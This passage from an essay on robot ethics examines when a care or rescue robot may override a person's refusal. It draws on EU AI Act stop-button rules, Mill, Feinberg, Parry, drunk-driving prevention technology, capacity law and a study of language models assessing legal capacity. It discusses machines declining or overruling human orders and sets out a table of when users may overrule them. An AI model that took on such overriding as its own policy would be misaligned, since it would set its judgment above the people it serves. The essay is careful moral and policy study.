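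In the corridor, the danger comes from the man. Stopping the robot takes away the woman's protection, so an unnecessary stop could lead to her death. The situation resembles the one in the factory only in that there is little time to act. A ventilator is also a machine, but for the same reason a hospital would not give every visitor a button to stop it.

The factory reasoning still applies to the robot's grip. A robot strong enough to hold a struggling man can crush his chest, and if he says he cannot breathe, the robot itself has become a danger and should loosen its arms at once. But this is no reason to cancel a call for help or leave the space between him and the woman.

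When a robot is holding someone, "stop" could mean freezing, which keeps the person in its arms, or opening its arms, which frees the person but requires the robot to move. A designer has to choose between these meanings before deciding who may give the command.

### Who holds the stop under Article 14

The EU's AI Act also requires a way to stop some systems, but it does not give that power to everyone. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban because they could harm people's health, safety or rights.

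Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a hospital, this might be a nurse or a technician. Article 14 is therefore closer to a list of authorised users than to a factory's red button, which anyone nearby can press. It doesn't give a violent stranger or Annie a way to stop the robot, although a manufacturer could choose to give Annie one.

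Article 26 does not require a man who buys a robot for his own flat to appoint a trained person to oversee it. He is not a deployer, because the Act's definition, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, excludes anyone using a system for a "personal non-professional activity". He would probably hold the stop button himself, and he could use it to stop the robot from helping someone he was attacking.

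None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Under the same regulation, those rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that counts as machinery would be subject to a version of Article 14 through those requirements. The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that nobody yet knows exactly how each safeguard will carry over.

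### When the robot holds the wrong person

A defender of the blanket veto can reply that the robot may be wrong about who the attacker is. Suppose it arrives late, sees the woman hit the man in self-defence, takes her for the attacker and restrains her. She tells it to let go. If the robot ignores refusals from attackers, it will ignore hers and hold her still while the man beats her. Under a blanket veto, it would release her.

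A simple calculation shows how sure the robot should be before it holds anyone. Let *H* be the harm the woman will suffer if the robot does nothing, and let *G* be the extra harm she will suffer if the robot holds her by mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the robot has identified the attacker correctly. Holding the person it suspects prevents *pH* of harm on average and adds (1 − *p*)*G*. It therefore does better than standing still only if:

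*p* > *G* / (*G* + *H*)

If *G* and *H* are equal, the robot has to be right more than half the time. If holding the victim would add three times as much harm as the original attack, it has to be right more than three-quarters of the time. The calculation assumes that holding the real attacker prevents all the harm, and it ignores the wrong of holding an innocent person, so the true threshold should be higher.

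This is a serious argument against restraint when the robot is unsure, and some designers may conclude that robots should never use force. It is a much weaker argument for a blanket veto. Calling for help or moving between two people is useful even when the robot doesn't know who started the fight. If they turn out to be practising judo, the robot has made an unnecessary call and got in their way. But if one of them is attacking the other, a blanket veto would let the attacker stop both responses.

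## Whose refusal counts

A robot can accept Annie's refusal and still hold the man in the corridor without contradicting itself, because Annie is refusing something meant for her own good, while the man is refusing to let the robot protect someone else. The main proposed solution to the dilemma relies on this difference. A person's refusal stops the robot from acting on them for their own sake, but not from giving other people the protection it owes them.

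### Consent as a power over one's own rights

The scope of consent is the set of matters over which a person's permission or refusal has moral force. It is limited because a person can release others only from duties they owe to that person. Annie can lend a neighbour her own car, but not someone else's. The robot owes Annie its help with the tablets, so she can release it from that duty. It owes the woman in the corridor protection from a beating, and the man can't release it from that duty on her behalf.

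John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may force a capable adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a ..." he wrote. This is now called the harm principle. It rules out forcing the tablets on Annie, but it does not permit force whenever someone else would lose out. Mill pointed out that a person who wins a job in a competitive examination does so at the other candidates' expense, and nobody should stop the winner.

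The American philosopher Joel Feinberg dealt with such cases by narrowing the definition of harm used in Mill's principle. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he counted something as a harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and wrongs them. The losing candidates are worse off, but nobody has wronged them. If the couple in the corridor turn out to be practising judo, neither is harming the other in this sense, even if both end up bruised, because they agreed to it.

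Feinberg's later book *Harm to Self* (1986) compares a person's authority over their own life to a state's sovereignty over its territory. A country has a right to keep foreign armies out even if it is badly governed, and Annie's refusal likewise counts even if her choice is unwise.

### Why an attacker cannot refuse to be stopped

The man cannot cancel the robot's duty to the woman, but that does not mean the robot may hold him. His arms still belong to him, just as the hospital visitor's kidney still belongs to the visitor when a surgeon's patient needs it. If protecting others were enough to override any refusal, the surgeon would be allowed to take the kidney without the visitor's consent.

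The man differs from the visitor because he is attacking someone. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, describes the standard view that attackers can lose their normal right not to be harmed. Philosophers often call this forfeiture, and they disagree about what causes it. *In defense of no one* (Bowen, 2025) quotes two explanations. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that attackers lack the right because they will otherwise violate their victims' rights. Jonathan Quong holds that it matters whether a person treats others as if they had no rights against the harm. The man in the corridor has lost his right on either view.

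The man attacking the woman has not lost all his rights. Parry notes that a victim who would lose very little by escaping a murderer should do that instead of killing him, because the murderer's life still matters. If the robot can protect the woman by standing in the way, it should not hold the man. If it does have to hold him, it should let go once he is no longer a danger. It must not make him take his blood-pressure tablets while holding him, because his attack on the woman has nothing to do with his blood pressure.

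The rule therefore also has to consider whether the person refusing is the attacker. If so, protecting someone else can justify overriding the refusal. If the person refusing is innocent, the robot needs a much stronger justification, and it may not have one.

### A table for overruling machines

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, apply a similar distinction to machines that decline orders. In this position paper for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, they argue that a machine should give its reasons for declining and that its user should sometimes have the last word. A user who overrules the machine has to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. Whether they can overrule it depends on why it declined:

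| Reason for declining | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

A robot's surroundings include other people, such as workers near an industrial robot. Slavkovik and colleagues treat these people differently from the user because they cannot consent to the risk as the user can. A surgeon, by contrast, may have good reason to insist on a risky approach that a medical robot has declined.

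The table's row for unethical and illegal orders seems to let an attacker get the robot's help by accepting liability. But an order to help beat someone also falls under the row for orders that are unsafe for another person, where the answer is "no". The robot would refuse if a "no" in one row overrode a "yes" in another. The table does not include this rule, so a designer would have to add it.

One of the paper's examples does not fit the table well. A blind person at a crossing tells a robot guide dog to go. The pedestrian light is green, but a driver is about to run the red light. Slavkovik and colleagues put this among the cases where the human should have no choice, alongside a nurse robot that ignores a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. The nurse robot example fits the table because someone else is in danger. The guide dog's owner is mainly endangering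 himself, so according to the table he should be able to overrule the robot.

The table and the discussion of the example can perhaps be reconciled, because the owner does not know about the car. His "go" means he wants to cross a safe road, and he has not accepted any risk. The conflict returns if the robot tells him about the car and he still insists on stepping out. The robot would then let him go if it followed the table, but not if it followed the discussion of the example.

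The paper also concerns a machine that refuses commands, whereas Annie is refusing the machine. The reasoning still applies, because it depends on who bears the risk, not on who gives the order. But a robot that wrongly overrides a refusal may be holding an innocent person by the arms, so a designer should require much stronger evidence of danger to others before the robot overrides a refusal than before it declines an order.

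### A drunk driver whose car will not start

A drunk man gets into his car and presses the start button, but the car detects the alcohol and does not move. He may be willing to risk his own life, but he can't accept the risk on behalf of the people he might hit. The car also does nothing to his body when it blocks an order that would endanger others. According to the table, he could not overrule the car.

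In 2021, the US Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require technology to prevent impaired driving in new cars. The technology must work without any action by the driver and be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". A final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, gives no date for the rule and says that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the alcohol limit.

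In June, The National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) reported that NHTSA was planning a simulator study with 48 drivers. The agency had still not formally proposed a rule by late October, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). The mandate has survived so far. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing its funding, though a bill to repeal the mandate was awaiting a committee vote.

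Accuracy is a large part of the reason for the delay. NHTSA warns that even a system that was right 99.9% of the time could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. The number could be even higher, since Americans take about 227 billion driving trips a year and one error per thousand trips would mean 227 million errors. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If cars tested every driver once per trip with that accuracy, they would block roughly 127 million drunk drivers and 227 million sober ones, so nearly two-thirds of the blocked drivers would be sober.

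The rule about risk to others does not justify the car in stopping a sober driver. Most sober drivers wrongly identified as drunk would lose only some time, but a few could lose much more, such as a woman trying to get away from a violent husband.

It also matters when the car intervenes. NHTSA thinks that preventing a drunk driver from setting off is likely to work, but that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. A car that stops in fast traffic may endanger more people than the drunk driver would have, and in that case protecting others can't justify overriding the driver.

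Mill thought that nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but that a policeman who is drunk on duty should be. He would also have allowed special restrictions on anyone convicted of drunken violence. American states do something similar with ignition interlocks, which stop convicted drunk drivers from starting their cars after drinking. NHTSA says these devices are effective. They also affect far fewer innocent people than testing every driver in the country would.

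### A contagious patient

Suppose Annie's illness is infectious and could kill other patients on her ward. She is dangerous to them, but she has not attacked anyone. Thomson's explanation of forfeiture might still apply to her, since Thomson's examples include an innocent man who is about to fall on somebody. Quong's explanation might apply only if Annie knew she was infectious and mixed with the other patients anyway.

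Even if Annie keeps all her rights, it may sometimes be permissible to override them to prevent a much greater harm to others. Parry gives two cases similar to hers. In one, Bob will die without a medicine that his doctor can give only as a gas, but he refuses it because his religion forbids one of the ingredients. Parry thinks it would clearly be wrong for the doctor to pump the gas into his room.

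In the other case, Bob is in hospital with a slipped disc and cannot move. Dave, in the next bed, will develop a lifelong debilitating condition unless he gets the gas immediately. Dave agrees to the treatment, but Bob still refuses to breathe the gas. Parry thinks the doctor may well be permitted to release it, even though the doctor may not override Bob's refusal to prevent Bob's own death. This is because Bob can refuse to let the doctor use Bob's good as a reason for releasing the gas, but he has no such control over Dave's good.

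This doesn't allow the surgeon to take the visitor's kidney. Bob breathes the gas only as a side effect, and Dave's treatment would work just as well if Bob's bed were empty, but the surgeon needs the visitor's body to save her patient. Many philosophers think using a person in this way is much harder to justify.

The danger to other patients is a reason to keep Annie away from them, but not to make her take the medicine if a room of her own would protect them just as well. The robot could bring her meals there and warn visitors to stay out. If she tried to walk into a ward full of people with weak immune systems, it could justifiably block the door while it called staff with the legal power to isolate her. Once she was no longer infectious, it would have to let her out, even if she was still ill.

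A designer should also check that concern for the ward isn't just an excuse to treat Annie. If the robot would not force the medicine on her when it would only stop her from infecting others, it should not force it on her when it would also improve her own health, because her refusal rules out her health as a reason to force treatment.

### A parent who refuses for a child

Suppose a boy has cut an artery, and a robot is about to press on the wound when his father tells it not to touch the boy. The robot should still stop the bleeding, because the father is not the one at risk. He is giving an order about his son's body, not refusing help for his own.

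But the same reasoning could make the robot ignore the father altogether. Parents also decide whether their children get braces or eat doughnuts, and a robot that treated these decisions as a stranger's opinions would be raising the child itself. Parents have special authority because somebody has to make decisions for a young child. In *Intervention and Consent*, Parry (2025) quotes the philosopher Cécile Fabre's observation that very young children are not morally able to give or withhold consent.

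A father may refuse a life-saving transfusion for himself because of his faith, even if everyone else thinks he is making a terrible mistake. But he holds his authority over his son for the boy's benefit, so he cannot use it to refuse a transfusion the boy needs to survive.

A parent's refusal of a vaccine is a harder case. Going without it may leave the child and other children worse off, but a doctor or a court usually has time to deal with the disagreement. A robot should act against a parent only if the child is in serious danger and nobody else can step in quickly enough. Older children complicate this further because they may have the capacity to refuse for themselves.

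### A victim who refuses to be defended

Suppose the woman in the corridor tells the robot to leave the man alone. The robot is protecting her for her own sake, so her refusal should count even though his doesn't.

Parry defends this conclusion with the case of a person trapped in a lift while an attacker saws through the cable. A passer-by could save the victim by shooting the attacker, but the victim is a committed pacifist and refuses. Parry thinks that if the refusal is valid, the passer-by should not shoot. The attacker has lost his right not to be shot, but shooting him also requires a good enough reason, which is normally the good of the victim. By refusing, the pacifist prevents the passer-by from acting for that reason, and the remaining reasons are too weak to justify killing the attacker.

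Seth Lazar, another philosopher, objects that a person's life is valuable from everyone's point of view, and that they can't change this by refusing help. Parry replies that Lazar's argument would also let a doctor force a blood transfusion on a patient who refuses it for religious reasons. He then imagines that an enemy has poisoned this patient, so that the transfusion would prevent a murder. Parry thinks this hardly makes forcing the transfusion easier to justify, although he mentions that one of the journal's editors was less sure.

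Parry makes an exception that matters for robots. He thinks a rescuer might be permitted to sprain an attacker's wrist to prevent a killing, even if the victim refuses the help. Preventing a serious injustice could justify such a small harm without any appeal to the victim's good. The robot in the corridor does not hurt the man at all, so if he is about to kill the woman, it might be allowed to hold him even if both of them object. It should not carry her to safety against her will, because it would then be using force on her for her own good.

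The woman may also not mean what she says. Parry reports that a victim's refusal seems most clearly decisive to him in a few kinds of cases, including those where the attacker and victim have a special relationship. This is a problem for a household robot, because a woman may refuse help against her husband when she fears what he will do after the robot lets go. As Parry notes in his later chapter, coercion can deprive a refusal of its moral force, and an attacker standing next to his victim is well placed to coerce her.

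Her refusal can't remove anyone else's protection. In another of Parry's cases, a kidnapper is torturing five members of a religious group, four of whom refuse to be rescued by force while one wants help. Most people think a rescuer may shoot the kidnapper for the sake of that one person. Parry reports the same intuition about a similar case even when the victims are one family. If the man in the corridor is also hitting the woman's son, the robot should defend the boy whatever his mother says, though her refusal might affect how it does so. Bowen argues in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* that when some of the people a permissible war of intervention is meant to help refuse it, their refusal can limit how the soldiers fight.

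In a special kind of case, Parry's theory lets one victim's refusal deprive other victims of protection. Suppose five people are in the lift, and the only way to save them is to throw a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Parry assumes, for illustration, that killing one bystander is justified only if it saves at least five people. If one of the five, Rafi, refuses to be saved, only four lives count in favour of throwing the grenade. The rescuer must then let all five die, although the other four wanted help.

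The obvious objection is that Rafi has a duty to let his life count, since this would save four others and burden him little. Parry denies that Rafi has this duty. His denial is hard to accept if people should rescue others when they easily can. But a robot that never endangers bystanders would not need to settle the question.

### How much risk to others is enough

Almost any refusal puts somebody else at some risk. If Annie becomes disabled, her family may have to look after her, and she may need a hospital bed that someone else could have used. If a woman falls on a steep walk, the people who come to rescue her could get hurt. If the slightest risk to others were enough to override a refusal, a robot could justify nearly any forced treatment by finding someone the refusal might affect.

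The table has the same problem. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a passenger who needs to get to the hospital and forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The table lets a user overrule a machine's objection to breaking the law, but it lets no one overrule an objection about the safety of the surroundings. The U-turn could prompt both objections, because it also creates some risk for other road users. Unless the safety rule applies only above a minimum level of risk, it would cover most of what a taxi does.

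Mill accepted that people who damage themselves usually affect those around them. He thought society should put up with this for the sake of freedom unless someone breaks a definite duty to another person or creates "a definite risk of damage". Mill thought that if a man drinks away the money his children need, society could punish him for failing them but not for drinking.

Annie's relatives may be worse off if she refuses her medicine, but she does not wrong them, so she does not harm them in Feinberg's sense. The robot should therefore not count their loss as a reason to force the medicine on her. If she is the only person looking after a small child, she does have a duty to that child, but the robot can protect the child by finding someone else to help instead of forcing Annie to take the medicine.

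This still leaves real wrongs that might not happen. Feinberg suggested that the more serious a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify preventing it. He also gave weight to the value of the risky activity. Driving shows why the threshold cannot be zero. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. Combined with the estimates of how often people drive, the death counts give roughly one death for every 10,000 drunk-driving episodes and one for every 8 million other trips. These figures are rough, since they come from different years and the dead include the drivers themselves, but they show that society accepts a small risk from sober drivers and forbids a risk hundreds of times larger.

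A designer could write the threshold for a robot as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the person refusing will seriously wrong someone else unless the robot acts, and let *H* be the harm that this would do. Let *F* be the harm that the robot would do to the person by overriding their refusal. It should override the refusal only if:

*pH* > *kF*

The number *k* is how many times greater the expected harm to others must be than the harm of the override. For a deliberate attacker, *k* might be one or less, since most people think killing a murderer to save a single victim is permissible. It should be much higher for an innocent person such as the infectious Annie. Parry's bystander example would make it about five.

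*H* counts only harm to other people. If Annie's illness is not infectious and her refusal wrongs nobody, *H* is zero, and the robot may not override her refusal, however ill she will become. Counting lost autonomy as one harm among others gave Annie the least protection in the worst illnesses, and this formula avoids that problem.

If a robot weighs a person's refusal against the total risk to others, tiny risks to many people can add up and outweigh the refusal. A robot in a railway station might calculate that it should detain everyone with a cold. The designer could prevent this by making the robot ignore risks no greater than those people ordinarily impose on each other. This threshold would have to vary from place to place, because the same cold could be far more dangerous in a ward for transplant patients.

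Designers cannot determine by measurement what *k* should be or how much risk is ordinary. These are moral choices, and the company that sells the robot should not make them alone. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is a good model because legislators set it in advance and can change it, and drivers can find out what it is before they drink.

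## When a refusal is valid and what to do without an answer

A robot should respect Annie's refusal to take her tablets if the decision is really hers and endangers nobody else. But she might think the tablets belong to another patient, or have too high a fever to understand what the robot tells her. She might also be asleep, in which case she hasn't refused. A robot therefore has to judge whether a refusal is valid, meaning that other people must respect it, and needs a way to decide what to do when a person cannot answer.

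### Mill's unsafe bridge

Mill opposed forcing capable adults to do things for their own good, but in *On Liberty* he says a passer-by may seize a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there is no time to warn him. Mill says this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill limits this exception in his next sentence, which Pomona College's *Paternalism* reprints. When harm was possible but not certain, he thought only the man himself could judge whether his reason for crossing was worth the risk. Mill thought others should warn him and then let him cross, unless he was a child, delirious or too distracted to think.

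This exception is the core of soft paternalism. Szerletics quotes Feinberg's 1971 definition in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*. Feinberg would let others protect a person from himself if his conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if they have to interfere briefly to find out whether it is voluntary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains the purpose of the brief interference with a version of the story in which the man speaks only Japanese and the people on the bank don't speak it. A soft paternalist would hold him back until someone could find out whether he knew the bridge was unsafe. If he knew and still wanted to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist would have to let him go. A hard paternalist might keep holding him even then.

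This reasoning would allow a robot at the bridge to block the path for a few seconds. It justifies much less interference with Annie, because she is in bed and the robot has plenty of time to ask her what she knows. If she thinks the tablets are someone else's, the robot can show her the label. Hospitals also protect refusals more strongly than Mill's example does, because they have to correct a capable adult's factual mistakes by talking, not by force.

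A refusal that looks like a mistake may instead reflect the person's values. The encyclopedia compares a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground with one who jumps because he believes in being spontaneous. The first is wrong about a fact, while the second has unusual values. Annie may refuse her tablets because she thinks they are poison, or because she would rather risk the illness than feel sick every morning. A robot can reasonably argue with her about whether the tablets are poison, but it has no special knowledge of how much nausea is worth accepting to reduce the risk of illness.

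Szerletics doubts that soft paternalism is as uncontroversial as people assume. A choice can be more or less voluntary, so someone has to decide how voluntary is enough. He also asks why voluntariness should matter at all, since falling into the river is just as bad for a man who chose the risk. The usual answer is that a person's authority over their own life matters more than the outcome. Anyone who accepts this still has to say who has that authority, which doctors and courts decide by testing capacity.

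### The four abilities

Most theorists agree on four abilities that a person needs in order to decide about their own treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes them roughly as follows:

- **Understanding:** Annie can grasp the basic facts about the illness and the tablets.
- **Appreciation:** she believes that these facts apply to her.
- **Reasoning:** she can compare the options and work out what would follow from each.
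- **Expressing a choice:** she can tell other people what she has decided, by speech or by some other signal such as a blink.

Appreciation is the least obvious of these. In one case, surgeons wanted to amputate an old woman's gangrenous feet and told her that she might die otherwise. She could repeat this back to them, but she also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She seems to have understood the warning without believing it. A Christian Scientist who expects prayer to heal him also rejects what his doctor says, but because of his religion. Clinicians are supposed to tell these two patients apart, and they can't do that by following a checklist.

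Some philosophers would also require a patient to imagine what each possible future would feel like. Dax Cowart was wrong about how he would feel as a blind man, but psychologists have found that most people misjudge how they will feel after most large changes in their lives. The requirement would be useless for deciding who may refuse treatment, because nearly everyone would fail it.

Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. Annie may be too drowsy from a painkiller to decide at noon but able to decide at four. A man with moderate dementia may follow an explanation in his own kitchen but lose track of it on an unfamiliar ward. Neither his diagnosis nor a general mental test, such as counting back from 100 in sevens, is enough to show whether he can make a given decision. The encyclopedia recommends assessing people when and where they are at their best, so a robot that gets a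 confused answer at noon has a reason to ask again at four.

Doubts about capacity will be common wherever care robots work. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, cite a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing-home residents. A robot in a nursing home would often be wrong if it assumed that every resident could decide, or that none could.

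Even a correct finding of incapacity does not permit the robot to use force. The final decision passes to somebody else, usually a relative, who should still consider what the patient wants now. Forced treatment may also fail if the patient fights it, and a patient with a long-term mental illness may stop trusting the people she will need again.

### Whether a riskier refusal needs more capacity

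Under a sliding scale, a patient needs more ability to make a dangerous decision than a safe one. The English Court of Appeal said in *Re T* in 1992, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Under a fixed threshold, the required ability stays the same however risky the decision is.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications that argued for or against the scale, and found that 22 favoured raising the threshold with the risk. The most common arguments for the scale are that it fits current medical and legal practice (17 publications) and that it balances patients' autonomy against their welfare (14). Seven point out that an assessor can wrongly let an incapable patient harm herself or wrongly overrule a capable one, and that the first error gets worse as the danger grows. One odd consequence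 of the scale is that Annie could be capable of accepting her tablets but incapable of refusing them. Supporters reply that these are different decisions, because little goes wrong if she accepts a safe drug by mistake.

Fogal and Schwan test both views on two invented patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are 40, with a history of moderate paranoia and mania and an infected toe that has already caused sepsis. Both refuse an amputation, partly out of paranoid distrust of the doctors, and they are equally able to understand and reason about the decision. But Hansel also has diabetes and a lung disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat Gretel's.

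Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should overrule Hansel and accept Gretel's refusal. A fixed threshold can't produce that result, because two people with the same abilities must both pass or both fail. A sliding scale can, but Fogal and Schwan think it misrepresents the reason for overruling Hansel, because the state of his lungs doesn't affect how well he thinks. The encyclopedia makes the same point with the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her ability stays the same when a place at chef school depends on the next one.

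If Hansel is as capable as Gretel, doctors who overrule him for his own good are overriding a decision they would have respected in her. Fogal and Schwan accept that this may sometimes be right, but they object to calling it incapacity, since that suggests there was no decision to override. They would rather measure the patient's autonomy separately and make doctors defend the override openly.

The scale also makes it easy to discount a choice one dislikes. An assessor who thinks a refusal is terrible will rate the stakes as high, raise the threshold and then find that the patient falls below it. Berens and Kim found the objection that the assessor's values affect the result in this way in eight of the publications they reviewed. Szerletics quotes Mill's complaint about an earlier version of the problem, that people who did "what nobody does" risked a lunacy hearing and the loss of their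 property. Mill also wrote that madhouse staff took even the inmates' sober statements of fact as further signs of delusion.

The scale can also work in a patient's favour. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia who had trouble swallowing. An assessor decided that she lacked the capacity to choose what to eat. After a speech and language therapist found that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, a psychiatrist decided that she had capacity. She had also received other support, so the new estimate may not explain the whole change. Still, it is strange that a therapist's opinion about food could help change whether she was judged capable of deciding.

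Twelve publications in the review take a middle position. They keep the threshold fixed but ask for stronger evidence, when the stakes are high, that the patient meets it. A simple calculation shows how this would work in a robot. Let *q* be the probability that Annie has capacity, let *H* be the harm she will suffer if the robot accepts a refusal she was unable to make, and let *W* be the wrong of overriding a refusal she was able to make. Accepting her refusal is the better bet if:

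*q* > *H* / (*H* + *W*)

If the harm is nine times as bad as the wrong, the robot should be 90% sure that she has capacity. If it is 99 times as bad, the robot should be 99% sure, and almost no patient could then refuse treatment for a deadly illness. That result depends on *W* being constant. Forcing a year of burn treatment on Cowart wronged him far more than forcing an aspirin on him would have. If *W* grows as fast as *H*, the robot needs no more certainty for a grave decision than for a trivial one.

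The calculation also includes only two options, although the robot can usually fetch a nurse instead. Asking for better evidence is a sensible response to doubt if it means that someone talks to Annie again, but it is no better than the sliding scale if the robot forces the tablets on her whenever the evidence falls short. A designer should also make the robot check Annie's understanding on some of the days when she says yes, because checking only when she says no tests whether she agrees with the robot.

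### The case of Ms B

In 2001, bleeding in her spinal cord left a woman known as Ms B paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She asked her doctors to switch it off, and they would not. Psychiatrists first doubted her capacity to make that decision. An independent assessment that August found that she had capacity, but the hospital kept ventilating her. In March 2002, after hearing evidence from Ms B in the hospital, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss ruled in *Re B* that she had been capable since August and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors switched off the ventilator and she died.

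The judge warned doctors not to confuse a patient's ability to decide with the decision itself, however grave the consequences. Ms B's decision could hardly have been graver, but it was still valid. So even if *Re T* is right that more serious decisions require more capacity, an ordinary intelligent adult must be able to have enough capacity for the most serious ones.

The case also matters for robots because a machine was already treating her. The ventilator was pushing air into her lungs against her will several times a minute, though the staff may have felt that leaving it running meant doing nothing. A robot that keeps feeding a patient after she says stop is also acting against her will, and her agreement when the meal began doesn't justify continuing.

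Parliament put the test of capacity into the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales. Assessors must presume that an adult has capacity, take all practicable steps to help her decide, and not treat a decision as incapable merely because it is unwise. Under section 3, she is unable to decide if she cannot do one of these things:

- understand the relevant information;
- retain it;
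- use or weigh it;
- communicate her decision.

The inability must also come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The information a patient must understand includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, so if she refuses life-saving treatment, she must understand that she may die. The stakes therefore affect what she must understand without raising the threshold for capacity.

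The test adds retention to the philosophers' list but doesn't list appreciation separately, so assessors tend to fit appreciation under "use or weigh". In *Broad concepts and messy realities*, Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) call such criteria broad and vague, and say that people find them hard to apply to the wide variety of patients they meet. A programmer can't simply copy "use or weigh" into a robot if trained assessors struggle with it.

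In law, capacity does not always determine whether a refusal must be respected, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision-Making Capacity*, doctors can often treat psychiatric inpatients against their will whether or not they have capacity, though this varies and clinicians are often reluctant to do it. A robot that followed local law exactly might therefore have to respect Annie's refusal on a medical ward but ignore the same refusal from an equally capable woman on a psychiatric ward.

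### Article 12 and the right to decide with help

Under Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention concluded that a state discriminates if it takes away people's right to decide because they fail a mental capacity test. The committee wants states to help people decide for themselves and to stop appointing others to decide for them.

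By this standard, section 3 looks unfair even when assessors apply it well. A healthy man can refuse an operation on a whim because he has no impairment of the mind or brain, but a woman with a learning disability who reasons no worse than he does could lose that right. Szerletics adds that a person's ability to decide depends partly on the people around them. The woman may manage a decision with a patient friend's help that she could not make alone, so a poor assessment result might show only that nobody helped her.

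A robot should therefore turn down the television, use pictures if Annie reads them more easily, and ask whether she wants her sister on the phone before it tests her. The English Act already requires such help, so the two approaches recommend the same thing up to this point.

The two approaches differ when a person can't be helped to decide. Suppose Annie is delirious with fever and is pulling out the drip that would bring the fever down. Nobody can support her through a decision in the next minute. The committee says that where it isn't possible to find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, which may differ from what they think is good for her. But Annie is clearly telling everyone to leave her alone. Anyone who stops her because she has always wanted to live is setting aside what she says now on the ground that she isn't thinking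 properly. That judgment is hard to distinguish from a finding of incapacity. The committee's approach may still be better at making people look for Annie's own wishes, but they must still decide when her words no longer express those wishes.

### What a robot could assess

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the cases of 234 adults. Turkish civil courts had sent these adults to a hospital board of a forensic doctor, a psychiatrist and a neurologist. Each model received anonymous case summaries and the relevant law, and had to choose one of five recommendations for each case, including no guardianship, a legal adviser, and guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency.

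Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the board most often, in 86.3% of cases, though the differences between the models were not statistically significant. The board recommended guardianship for mental illness or deficiency in 65.8% of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with the board that often, which makes the 86.3% less impressive. The models gave consistent answers when the researchers repeated the test about a month later.

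The models did worst on guardianship for old age, disability or serious illness, where their accuracy was only 29.6%. Turkish law allows this kind of guardianship only if the person requests it. The summaries did not record whether the person had done so, so the models had to decide without that information.

Doctors had also done the hardest part of the work beforehand. A summary might state that a woman had impaired insight and judgment, but a robot at her bedside would have to notice this from what she said and did. A court that appoints a guardian settles many decisions for a long time, so even perfect agreement with the board would not show that a model could judge whether Annie can refuse one tablet this afternoon. Aydogan and colleagues want such systems only to support experts, under supervision.

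A robot could probably check some of the simpler abilities. It could ask Annie to explain in her own words what may happen without the tablets, then ask again ten minutes later to see whether she remembers. Weighing and appreciation are harder to check, because a fluent answer may hide a delusion like that of the woman with the gangrenous feet.

Underestimating a person's capacity to refuse is just as worrying as overestimating it. A stroke can cause aphasia, which impairs speech or the understanding of language but may leave much of a person's judgment intact. The review *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia* suggests that adapting communication to the condition may help assessors avoid underestimating these patients, though it calls the evidence limited and preliminary. A robot that judged capacity from speech could easily mistake difficulty finding words for impaired thinking.

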